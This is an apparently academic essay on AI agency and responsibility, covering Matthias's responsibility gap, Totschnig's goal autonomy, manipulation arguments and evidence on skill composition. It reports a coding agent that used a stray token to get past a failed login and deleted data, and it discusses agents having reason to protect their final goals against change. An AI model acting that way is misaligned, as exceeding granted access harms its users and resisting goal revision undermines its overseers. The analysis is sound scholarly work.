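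The designers' surprise is non-trivial, though not co-produced, since the agent was not trying to overturn anyone's assumptions. It is much better evidence that they could not have foreseen a combination than the surprise of someone who failed to look something up. But surprise can excuse designers only for a while, because another company that has read about the burglaries cannot claim to be surprised by them.

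### How Matthias reaches the responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias draws a moral and legal conclusion from the way machines learn. He begins with ordinary devices, whose operating manuals describe how they will behave and so transfer control from the manufacturer to the user. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, we hold him responsible, but if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because users shouldn't expect a candle to explode. Matthias thinks that in both cases we hold responsible whoever had control. Drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, he says that people can justly be held responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts.

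He then follows programmers through a series of techniques, and argues that they give up more knowledge or control as the techniques advance.

| Technique | What people still write or choose | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit program | Every instruction | Nothing, since they can find and correct each error |
| Expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules | The facts and rules | Control over the order in which the system uses them |
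| Neural network | The layout, the inputs and outputs, and the training examples | A readable record of what the network has learned or failed to learn |
| Reinforcement learning during use | The reward and the learning procedure | A finished product to test, since the system keeps changing and has to make mistakes in order to learn |
| Genetic algorithm, which breeds solutions from earlier ones | The symbols that make up a solution, and the test for survival | The choice of solution |
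| Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs | The test for survival | Authorship of the finished program |
| Autonomous agent | The agent's purpose and its starting abilities | Sight of the agent while it acts, and often the chance to step in |

In Matthias's example of a genetic algorithm, each candidate solution is a chain of left and right turns through a maze. The computer discards chains that keep hitting walls and splices together pieces of the more successful ones until a chain leads to the exit. The programmer chose the available turns but not the route. In genetic programming, the programmer does not write the resulting program either. Matthias says that by this stage the coder has become a "creator of software organisms".

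One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts in an office tower that learn from the building's traffic how to shorten waiting times. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but Matthias says the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this wait. His argument runs as follows.

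1. People justly answer for an action only if they have enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict its particular actions well enough to control them.
3. So they do not justly answer for those actions.
4. Nobody else has the necessary knowledge and control either.
5. So for some harmful actions of learning machines, nobody justly answers.

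Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. The term now usually means a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility, because a learning machine chose the act. He attributes the behaviour to the machine but does not suggest blaming it. He thinks society must either face the gap or stop using such machines, and he considers stopping unrealistic. Porter (2021) observes that unforeseen harms give arguments of this kind their credibility.

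Some critics deny that responsibility requires control. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, point out that parents and producers sometimes answer for harms they did not control. But even if Matthias is right about responsibility, he may have overestimated how much knowledge and control designers lose.

Some of the losses of control that Matthias lists fit present-day agents better than others. Developers of language models usually stop changing the weights before release, so they can test the same model that customers will use. The makers of lifts that keep learning once installed cannot do that. But his description of an agent that acts where its maker cannot see it fits a coding agent very well, and what a coding agent does still depends on files and error messages that its developers never saw.

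### Predicting an act and predicting its type

Suppose a man gets drunk at a party, drives home and hits a pedestrian. By then his reflexes are too poor for him to avoid the collision, but we blame him because he could have stayed sober. Philosophers call this "tracing" his responsibility back to an earlier choice. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009), co-written by the Fischer whose account of control Matthias used, considers how much a person must be able to foresee when making the earlier choice.

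Fischer and Tognazzini discuss Jeff, a character invented by the philosopher Manuel Vargas. At fifteen, Jeff turns himself into a jerk because he thinks it will attract girls. Years later, as a manager, he lays off a group of employees with great insensitivity. The teenage Jeff could not have foreseen that he would mistreat those people on that day, and perhaps not that he would ever lay anyone off. But he could have foreseen that the character he was acquiring would lead him to treat some people badly. Fischer and Tognazzini think that this is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reports that some philosophers disagree and require a belief that exactly the kind of event that occurred could result, while others accept a more general belief.

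Matthias anticipated something like this reply. He allows that a manufacturer might know that 97 per cent of its lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, but he thinks this figure does not help us assign responsibility because it is no guarantee against errors. Responsibility does not seem to need a guarantee, though. The drunk driver also has only probabilities to go on, and most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, but we still hold those who do hit someone responsible.

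People could likewise have foreseen that an agent might misuse a stray credential, though not the particular deletion at PocketOS. They could also have foreseen, with near certainty, that some agent would eventually cause harm. That description is so broad that nearly every accident would count as foreseen, and it would not help us tell careful designers from careless ones. A useful description must be specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, a firm that knows agents sometimes use stray credentials can restrict its tokens.

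Sometimes nobody has such a description beforehand. The engineers with the calendar and delivery tools could predict that their agent would make mistakes, but that prediction would not have led them to hide the delivery schedule. None of the agent's bookings was a mistake on its own. Matthias's claim about the loss of prediction holds for a combination like this, at least the first time it happens.

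### Control without choosing each act

Matthias's own examples show that designers can keep a good deal of control without choosing each act. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use where no senior pathologist is available. Its makers designed it to assume cancer when in doubt, so it very rarely misses a tumour but more often alarms a healthy patient. They cannot say which healthy patients it will alarm, but they decided which kind of error would be more common, and Matthias says they decided correctly.

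The makers of the lifts could similarly add a written rule, outside the part that learns, that gives anyone who has waited five minutes the next available lift. The system would go on learning, and the executive would get to his meeting. They could also test the lifts in a simulated building, or decide not to sell them. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point". A manufacturer that sells lifts knowing roughly how they fail had control over whether those failures would affect anyone. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, count designers among a machine's "enablers", who may have indirect control over an act they took no direct part in.

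Matthias doubts that society can hold learning machines back, because it needs them for tasks such as planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. He may be right, but a firm can still delay or restrict a particular product, and being unwilling to accept the losses from stopping is different from being unable to stop. His point about supervision is stronger. A diagnostic machine meant for places without experts would be pointless if an expert had to check every diagnosis. Likewise, a person who had to approve every command of a coding agent would lose much of the benefit of having one.

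Designers can control even combinations they have not foreseen. PocketOS could have prevented the deletion without foreseeing it, by giving the token only the power its job required. But such limits also rule out useful combinations that nobody has thought of, and they did not help in the delivery schedule case, where the company's agent used both tools exactly as permitted.

Learning does mean that designers no longer specify an agent's particular acts, and often that they cannot foresee them. When the agent also works quickly and out of sight, they may have little control while it acts. But the agent does not necessarily gain the control they lose. If engineers straighten a river and it later floods a town, they have lost control of the water without the river gaining it. Matthias writes that the designer gradually transfers control "to the machine itself", but soon afterwards that the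 programmer transfers part of it to the environment, which is a very different claim. The PocketOS agent's environment contributed to what it did, since it sent its command partly because of a login error and a token that somebody had left in a file.

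## The view that actions are an agent's own only if its goals are

Designers may lose control of an agent without the agent gaining it, so their loss of control isn't enough to make an unexpected action the agent's own. Some philosophers think the agent also needs goals of its own. They can accept most of what Turing and Matthias said about learning, and agree that an agent may find a way of working that its designers neither specified nor foresaw. But they trace the agent's reasons for each step back to a goal that somebody else gave it. A coding agent, for example, looks for a token to get past a failed login, and it needs to get past the login to do a job that a customer assigned. It would have combined its skills just as inventively for a different job.

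Popa also traced an AI system's final goals back to people, but the claim here is only that the action is not the agent's own. The action may not be anyone else's either. For example, a sleepwalker's trip to the kitchen is not fully his own act, but nobody else set it.

### Choosing means and choosing ends

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig builds on the distinction between operational and goal autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). A self-driving car has operational autonomy because it works out for itself what to do in each situation, but people chose its goal of driving safely and efficiently from one place to another. Totschnig equates full autonomy with goal autonomy, the capacity to "give oneself the law", as Immanuel Kant put it. His example is an agent that decides by itself to pursue knowledge or justice.

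An agent does not meet this standard just by setting its own sub-goals. Totschnig mentions a computer model whose inventors require an autonomous agent to set its own agenda of goals. He points out that they also give the agent a fixed ordering of preferences, which ultimately decides what goes on the agenda.

The agents Totschnig had in mind have a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome and so determines which is best. An agent that runs on a language model typically takes its immediate goal from the text of each new request. Its goals change many times a day, but the people who write the requests make those changes.

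### Can a rational agent change its final goal?

According to Totschnig, most writers on the long-term risks of AI have thought that an artificial agent could never be fully autonomous. He calls their reasoning the finality argument.

1. A rational agent judges every possible action by how well it serves the agent's current final goal.
2. Giving up that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
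3. So a rational agent never gives up its final goal.

Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips a day, has ten days left, and wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. If it keeps this goal, it will make 100. If it rewrites itself after the first day so that it wants cakes, it will make ten paperclips and many cakes. When it compares the two plans, it does not yet care about cakes, so it keeps its goal.

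Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, presented in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal might be. In a famous example, he imagined a superintelligent machine that turns the whole universe into paperclips because that was the goal it started with. Its intelligence would not necessarily lead it to see that paperclips are not worth so much effort. Others have drawn hope from the same reasoning, since a machine with the goal of serving humanity would never abandon it.

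People sometimes change their ultimate aims. Someone who has given years to a political cause may leave it and devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that such a person never had a final goal. They say her instincts and social influences pulled her in different directions at different times, and that engineers can build a machine without this flaw. Totschnig concedes that the reply has some force. His own objection is that the finality argument wrongly separates what an agent wants from what it believes about the world.

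Totschnig gives two reasons. First, an agent has to interpret its goal, and its interpretation depends on what it knows. If a machine has used up all the paper in the universe and everyone who might have used paperclips, it is unclear whether the bent wires it makes are still paperclips. Technical definitions don't remove the difficulty, because they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. We would not know how to carry out an instruction that mentioned phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Second, he argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that an agent has reason to pursue a goal only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it.

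Totschnig is right that we cannot predict how a learning agent will come to understand its instructions, but this does not show that the agent chooses its goal. When he concludes that "for all practical purposes" we must treat its reinterpretation as full autonomy, he confuses what designers can foresee with what the agent decides. A cook asked for "something light" may surprise her host with the dish she serves and still be doing what he asked.

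His argument about validity is more relevant, because an agent that dropped a goal after finding no value in it would be judging its own goals. But understanding what would justify a goal may not change what an agent pursues. For example, an anthropologist can learn why a religion forbids a food and keep eating it.

Totschnig did not think that his argument applied to the machines of 2020. He pointed out that a self-driving car cannot learn anything outside road traffic, so it will never doubt the point of driving. Language models are much less limited. They have been trained on a great deal of writing about ethics and about what makes a goal worth having, and they can discuss whether a particular goal is sensible. Experiments can now partly test whether such knowledge could lead an agent to revise its own goals.

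The more recent *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) attacks the finality argument without assuming anything about values. It denies that an agent that abandons its goal has failed to take the means to its ends. In one example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so there seems to be no time at which she neglects a goal she has. A critic discussing the paper on the website LessWrong replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and chooses something that will defeat it.

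The critic seems to be right if Marian wants the wall to be blue, whatever she may want tomorrow. Another participant in the discussion puts the difference in symbols. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t. Let V₀ be the standard by which the agent judges things now, and V_t the standard it will have at time t. An agent might then try to maximise either of these expected totals:

E[Σ V₀(s_t)]

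E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

An agent that uses V₀ judges the future by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. An agent that uses V_t cares only about satisfying whatever goals it has at the time, so it would do best to give itself very easy goals, which is not what Kant had in mind. The paper's author replies that the argument does not depend on either formula, and that AI systems may keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. Even if an agent can let a goal lapse without being irrational, it has not thereby given itself a new one.

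In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary in the journal that published Totschnig's paper, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) agrees that the finality argument fails, but for a different reason. The argument assumes that an agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly. That would take a model as complex as reality, which no agent can have, so an agent might change its utility function by mistake. Real systems may also settle for an action that is good enough, or prefer a safe action to a risky one with a higher expected score, and Dennis thinks such a system might alter its utility function deliberately. Only a deliberate change would support Totschnig's view, since an agent that changes its goal by accident has not decided to change it.

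Dennis also questions whether a fully autonomous agent needs to be able to change its final goal. A machine whose fixed goal is the good of humanity might make paperclips while people need them, then judge that there are enough and turn to something else. Totschnig would presumably reply that its final goal is still fixed. But Dennis points out that on some of the theories of value Totschnig considers, an AI would discover values that it could never change, and he would still call it fully autonomous. If that is right, a fixed goal does not by itself rule out autonomy. Autonomy may instead depend on whether the agent found the goal for itself or got it from someone else, though Dennis says it is unclear whether Totschnig requires an agent to find its own goal.

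### The argument from history

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä believe it matters a great deal where an agent's values come from. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they note that people who deny that robots are moral agents usually argue that robots lack some capacity, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. Engineers then promise to build robots that have it. Hakli and Mäkelä grant that the engineers will succeed. They imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values, and adopts those it thinks are best supported by reasons. They argue that even this robot might not be autonomous, because of how it came to be that way.

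This view relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's claim that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful reflection she has come to value many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. After failing to persuade her, he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase her competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves it, and endorses her new life whenever she thinks about it. The two women are alike in every relevant psychological respect, but Mele says only Ann is autonomous.

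Mele's condition concerns what he calls pro-attitudes, which include values and preferences. A person does not authentically hold a pro-attitude if she is compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion herself. She is compelled only if she cannot get rid of the attitude, seriously weaken it, or bring about conditions in which she could do either. Mele extends this to agents who never had other values to erase. If a devil created someone with values she could not shed, those values would be both innate and compelled.

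Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in this position, even robots that learn. A robot needs an objective, such as a reward to maximise, before it can learn anything, because without one it would have no motivation to act. Its engineers supply that objective and the robot cannot get rid of it, so everything it learns builds on an attitude that is not authentically its own. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to question what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing the same.

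An agent that runs on a language model does not fit this description exactly, because its developers use rewards in training but the finished model does not need to calculate them. But training has left dispositions in the model's weights, and the model ordinarily cannot retrain itself. Hakli and Mäkelä could apply their argument to these dispositions instead of to the reward.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument seems to apply to people as well. Nobody chooses to dislike pain or to want company, and hardly anyone can stop. Hakli and Mäkelä expect this objection and answer that autonomy is compatible with outside influences on a person's character, and that only certain kinds of influence undermine it, including engineering. But they also say that the source of a compulsion need not be an agent. If so, evolution can compel us as effectively as an engineer can compel a robot, and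 they haven't explained why the values it gives us are any more authentic. They might say that people have enough other values to set against the ones they cannot shed, as the mercenary did. But that would be a difference in what an agent can do now, and they had granted the robot every such capacity. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they still hold that a robot's history deprives it of autonomy.

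### A goddess, an operator and a parent

Mele also devised a case in which the manipulation takes place before the person exists, which De Marco and Cyr describe in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024). A goddess called Diana wants an event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that its past and its laws allow only one future. She knows both, so she can create a zygote, a fertilised egg, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will perform the act that causes the event. Many people judge that Ernie is not responsible for the act. Some philosophers argue that since Ernie is not relevantly different from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. Mele is agnostic about whether determinism rules out responsibility, according to *The Parallel Manipulation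 Argument*.

The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined even closer control in *The Importance of Free Will* (1981). She described an android that looks and behaves like a human being, but whose every action, choice and thought is programmed. A programmer updates it from day to day or even moment to moment, and nothing it does is unexpected. Wolf concluded that gratitude and resentment towards it would be out of place, because it is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

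*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* objects that Wolf's programmer is an operator, and that the android resembles a remotely controlled submarine. If so, resenting the android makes sense, because it amounts to resenting the person at the controls. In another of the essay's examples, a paranoid man called Ted builds a robot that runs by itself and shoots anyone whose face is not on its list of friends. The robot adds people to the list when it sees Ted speaking calmly with them at the door, so it spares the regular postman but kills his substitute. According to the essay, the robot's agency derives entirely from Ted's, and the same would be true of any machine that people design or train, however much it surprised them.

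Ted's robot is a poor test of that claim because Ted specified the substitute's death through his rule that the robot would shoot every unlisted stranger. He did not give the robot several skills and leave it to find a way to use them together.

A designer who sets an agent's skills but not how it combines them has something in common with several of these characters, and with an ordinary parent.

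| | Chooses the agent's basic values? | Knows of the particular act beforehand? | Aims at that act? | Can correct the agent later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf's programmer | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes, at any moment |
| Mele's goddess | Yes, through the zygote | Yes | Yes | She has no need to |
| Developer of a trained agent | Largely, through data and rewards | Not if the combination is new | No | Yes, by retraining or withdrawing it |
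| Parent | Partly, through upbringing | No | No | To some extent, for some years |

Like the goddess Diana, the developer shaped the agent's values from the beginning but, like a parent, does not know what the agent will do with them. Diana's case is disturbing mainly because she chose Ernie's act and built him to perform it. Nobody chose the delivery bookings that showed burglars which houses were empty, so the engineers resemble parents with respect to those bookings.

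The programmers' position would change if they learned of the combination before release. Suppose they ran a thousand copies of the delivery agent in a simulated city, noticed that it avoided days when customers were away, and released it because this reduced failed deliveries. They would then have chosen an agent partly for what it would do, much as Diana did, although they would still not know which deliveries it would move.

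Unlike any developer, Diana knows the future exactly. De Marco and Cyr report an argument by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias that nobody could predict a person perfectly, even in a deterministic universe, so cases such as Ernie's prove nothing. But manipulation does not seem to require perfect prediction. Few people would change their minds about Ernie if there had been a slight chance that he would faint before acting. A developer who has never thought of a combination of skills is in a very different position from Diana's, because the developer has made no prediction about it.

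Another account of what is wrong with manipulation fits training surprisingly well. Gideon Yaffe compares a man whom a ruler has kept in a dark room since early childhood, to make him docile, with a man who suffers the same confinement through bad luck. As De Marco and Cyr (2024) explain in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, Yaffe thinks the difference is that the ruler monitors the result. The prisoner's life can therefore go in fewer ways, because the ruler would step in to make him docile again if he began to think independently, whereas the unlucky man would turn out differently.

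Reinforcement learning corrects a model in a similar way, but a reward for passing tests depends only on whether the model succeeds, so an agent that reached the right result through a strange combination of skills would not be corrected. On Yaffe's account, then, developers may restrict an agent's ends a good deal while leaving its means quite open. De Marco and Cyr object that keeping track of a victim cannot be essential, because the victim seems just as unfree if the manipulators die as soon as they have done their work. Diana could die at that point without changing the outcome, since she has planned for everything, but a developer could not plan a combination of skills that had never occurred to anyone.

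### Whether origins matter

The argument from history becomes more general if we treat design itself as covert manipulation. De Marco and Cyr note that Robert Kane calls this kind of influence "covert non-constraining control". Its victims do what they want, but someone else has arranged what they want. This differs from merely limiting someone's options. If a gangster orders his henchman to hurt a rival and lets him choose the method, we still blame the henchman if he was glad to do it. We would judge him differently if someone had secretly made him unable to conceive of leaving the rival alone.

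On this argument, a machine's designers determine both what it can choose from and how it chooses. Letting it rewrite its own code would not free it, because its original design would determine which changes counted as improvements. Random numbers would not help either, because the designers decided to use them. People also give a company its purpose, but unlike any part of a machine, its directors have wills of their own and can vote to change that purpose.

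Even so, a sufficiently weak design might leave room for responsibility. If engineers build a robot to make people happy, give it only a general idea of what happiness is, and let it learn the rest from the people it meets, they have steered it in a general direction, as parents and teachers steer a child. It is hard to say that they arranged each thing it later wants. Nobody has established how weak a design would have to be, or how to measure this. Anthropic's stated aim of a helpful, honest and harmless model sounds weak, but the training that serves such an aim can be very detailed. An agent also doesn't acquire goals of its own just because its designers left something open, since its users or chance may settle it instead.

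Other philosophers deny that origins matter at all. They are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions in a deterministic universe, and some accept that Beth and Ernie are responsible too. Harry Frankfurt held that how freely someone acts does "not depend on the origin of the conditions" that lead to the choice. According to De Marco and Cyr, Michael McKenna recommends starting from ordinary people in a deterministic universe. He says an open-minded person would not be sure that these people lack responsibility, and should be equally unsure about victims of manipulation if there is no relevant difference. He also points out that some new parents and religious converts change suddenly in ways they neither foresee nor control, but we don't excuse what they do afterwards.

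If Frankfurt is right, whether an AI agent's actions are its own depends only on what the agent is like now. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models fail this test as well, because responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to things and regards its actions as its own. It argues this partly on the grounds that training rewards a model for predicting text, so the model's competence comes from recognising patterns and not from grasping meaning. This inference is weak because a training objective doesn't determine how a network achieves it. Predicting text also describes pretraining better than the later stages of training. We would have to study the model itself to find out whether it commits itself to anything.

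*Artificial Persons* (2026) considers the worry that training gives a language model values it did not author. It replies that a conception of autonomy that excluded every such agent would exclude humans too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that values must come from nowhere to be one's own, but it does not show that any present system can revise its values as the mercenary did. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on the debate about Totschnig's paper, suspects that philosophers are projecting a human self-image onto future AI and should ask whether this is sensible.

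Even if an agent's history affects whether its values are its own, it may not have the same effect on everything the agent does with those values. Suppose that Beth, some months after the brainwashing, solves an old problem in logic by joining two techniques that nobody had combined before. The dean is to blame for her long hours, and we may doubt that her devotion to logic is really hers. But he did not find the proof, and it would be absurd to credit him with it. McKenna similarly says that manipulated people can be responsible for what they do but not for the characters from which they act. An AI agent with borrowed goals might likewise have found a new combination of skills itself, unless the combination was already in what it learned from.

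## Whether the combination was already in the training data or the base model

An agent that copied a combination of skills from its training text did not find that combination itself. If the base model was already producing the combination before reinforcement learning (RL) began, RL may only have made it more common. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and people now use the phrase for the suspicion that whatever such models write was already somewhere in their data. Nobody can read all the data to check, so researchers have relied on theory, counting, and small experiments in which they know exactly what the model was trained on.

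### Why a model need not have seen a combination

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that a model can become good at most combinations of skills even if most of them never appeared in its training data. They assume that understanding any short piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a very large set. In one of their examples, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader has to know how pronouns work, what "because" implies, and something about councils and demonstrations. Another text with an ambiguous pronoun will also require knowing how pronouns work, but in combination with quite different skills.

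Arora and Goyal also assume that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding. A model that cannot determine whether the councilmen or the demonstrators feared violence will give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.7. A competent reader would have a loss of zero. They call the difference excess loss. The rest of a model's loss on text is unavoidable, because writers may continue a sentence in many ways. They assume that a model's average loss on the questions closely follows its excess loss on ordinary text.

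Their last assumption is a scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to the results of training many models. One version is

L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 1.61 is the unavoidable loss and the other two terms are the excess. If developers make both the model and its data ten times larger, the excess falls by roughly half.

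The argument about combinations starts with a model that fails on 10 per cent of text pieces. Because the pieces mix skills at random and the model fails on few of them, it must be fairly good at most of the skills. If the pieces are joined in pairs, and a double piece counts as a failure when the model fails on either half, the model will fail on up to 20 per cent of double pieces. A model ten times larger fails on about 5 per cent of single pieces, and therefore on about 10 per cent of double ones. If we treat each pair of skills as one compound skill, the larger model is as good at pairs as the smaller model was at single skills. Another tenfold increase gives the same result for groups of four, and another for groups of eight.

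This reasoning doesn't require the model to have seen a particular pair or group of skills. Arora and Goyal imagine 10,000 skills and a model that handles them well one at a time after training on 10¹⁰ tokens. A larger model trained on 10¹³ tokens should handle most groups of eight. There are more than 10²⁷ such groups, so the training text could contain examples of only a tiny fraction of them.

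How far Arora and Goyal's result applies to an agent depends on its assumptions. It assumes that text mixes skills at random, which real text does not do, though it allows for separate clusters such as news and mathematics. It covers a model's understanding of text like its training data, not writing or acting through tools. It also concerns averages, so a model may fail to learn many combinations. The theory gives a good reason to reject the idea that a model must have copied any combination it handles well, but we can't use it to determine whether the model copied a particular one.

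### Counting the cases in Skill-Mix

Arora and Goyal also tested writing, with Yu, Kaur and other colleagues, in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They listed about 100 skills that have Wikipedia entries and about 100 fairly rare topics, then picked a few skills and a topic at random and asked a model for a short text on the topic that used all of the skills. For example, they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write about duelling using a metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is true of most cases). GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a duellist who is as sure he will win as that an object will fall, who must be nimble because most duellists of his reputation are, and who would blame any defeat on uneven ground. The final answer had to have fewer sentences than skills, so at least one sentence had to use more than one skill. The task is therefore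 a composition, because each skill limits how the writer can use the others. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer such a question.

With 100 skills there are 75,287,520 groups of five, and 100 topics bring the number of possible requests to about 7.5 billion. The researchers later removed 17 common skills from their list of 101, which left about 3.1 billion requests. These numbers prove little by themselves, because training sets also contain billions of sentences. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how many of the combinations a training set would contain by chance. They concluded that more than a third of a model's successes must be new if

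α_k > (3/2) · p_s^k · p_t · L

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| k | Number of skills in the request | 5 or 6 |
| α_k | Share of requests on which the model earns full marks in at least one of three attempts | For GPT-4, about 0.12 with five skills and 0.08 with six |
| p_s | Average share of short passages that show a given skill | At most 0.0144 |
| p_t | Average share of short passages on a given topic | At most 0.0022 |
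| L | Number of sentences in the training text, and so of places where a passage could start | At most 5 × 10¹⁰ |

If skills and topics occur independently, the chance that a passage contains five particular skills and a particular topic is p_s⁵ · p_t. Multiplying by L gives the expected number of such passages in the training text, which is about 0.07. The text would contain an example for at most 7 of every 100 possible requests, while GPT-4 succeeded on 12 of every 100. Even if it succeeded on every request that had an example, about five of the twelve successes would be new. The factor of 3/2 in the formula raises the threshold from 0.07 to 0.10, which GPT-4 narrowly passes. With six skills the threshold is 0.0015, and GPT-4's score is about 54 times that.

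The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that skills occur independently of one another. Skills such as metaphor and loaded questions are probably common in essays, speeches and fiction, and scarce in instruction manuals. Suppose the listed skills all occur only in the same half of the text, and independently of one another within it. A given pair would then occur together twice as often as Yu and colleagues assumed, a group of five 16 times as often, and a group of six 32 times. The five-skill result would fail, but the six-skill result would hold. Under this sort of clustering, the five-skill result fails if pairs occur together just over 4 per cent more often than chance predicts, while the six-skill result holds until pairs occur together about 2.2 times as often as chance predicts. Yu and colleagues checked independence for pairs, but larger groups were too expensive to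 check. A check on pairs would probably reveal a doubling, but could easily miss an excess of 4 per cent.

The other inputs are uncertain too. OpenAI has kept GPT-4's training data secret, so the researchers estimated the frequencies from RedPajama, a public collection built to imitate the data behind Meta's LLaMA models. If GPT-4 trained on ten times as much text, the five-skill result would no longer hold. The six-skill result would still hold, but not if the clustering just described were also taken into account. GPT-4's scores also come from at most 100 requests for each number of skills, so luck could explain the narrow margin for five. The six-skill result is fairly good evidence that a language model of 2023 could write combinations it had not read, and the five-skill result adds little further evidence.

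Experimenters can avoid such estimates by generating all of a model's training data themselves. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network to rewrite strings of letters by applying one rule at a time. After RL, the network also wrote valid steps that each merged two or more rules, although no step in its original training data did so. However, these skills are much simpler than a coding agent's.

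In Skill-Mix, a person chose which skills GPT-4 had to combine, and the model worked out only how to fit them together. Nobody asked the PocketOS agent to combine a file search with a web request. Knowing that a model can combine skills on request isn't enough to predict when it will combine them unasked.

### How repeated attempts can reveal an ability

A combination that was missing from the data may still have been within the base model's reach before RL. Researchers usually look for it by giving the base model many attempts at the same problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

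pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c that succeed, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include at least one success. A small difference in p matters a lot when k is small and much less as k grows.

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 0.25 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.47 | almost 1 |
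| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 10 billion | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If an RL-trained model solves far more problems than its base model on the first attempt, but the two solve the same problems when each has 256 attempts, then RL probably taught the model to choose more often a solution that it could already produce. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is what usually happens when developers use RL to improve mathematical reasoning. Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied in the same year that sufficiently long RL training can teach a model to solve problems that its base model fails to solve even with many attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues describe both positions, and researchers have since done a good deal of work to decide between them.

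Pass@k can exaggerate what a base model can do, because it normally checks only the final answer and not the reasoning. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses per question would include the right answer for about 64 per cent of the questions. Equal scores at a large k are therefore better evidence of selection when a lucky guess is unlikely, as when a long computer program has to pass many tests.

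### Evidence that RL selects

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model for mathematics, got wrong before RL and right after it. Before RL, the model had always chosen the most probable next token. When the researchers instead let the base model choose at random among likely tokens, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts at each. Its average pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, was 0.235 for one attempt, 0.60 for four and 0.91 for sixteen.

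These problems were never far beyond the base model's ability, since nearly a quarter of its single attempts succeeded. It failed the original test because it followed only one path. The experiment is convincing evidence that RL selected existing solutions to these 29 problems, but it provides little evidence about problems the base model solves once in a million attempts.

Some of the improvement in a related model came from learning to format its answers. The reward required a correct answer in a particular format, such as inside a pair of tags. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a short period of RL raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5 to 17.5 per cent, while the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent. In one case the model had already worked out before RL that the answer was 7, and afterwards it did much the same arithmetic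 and added the tags.

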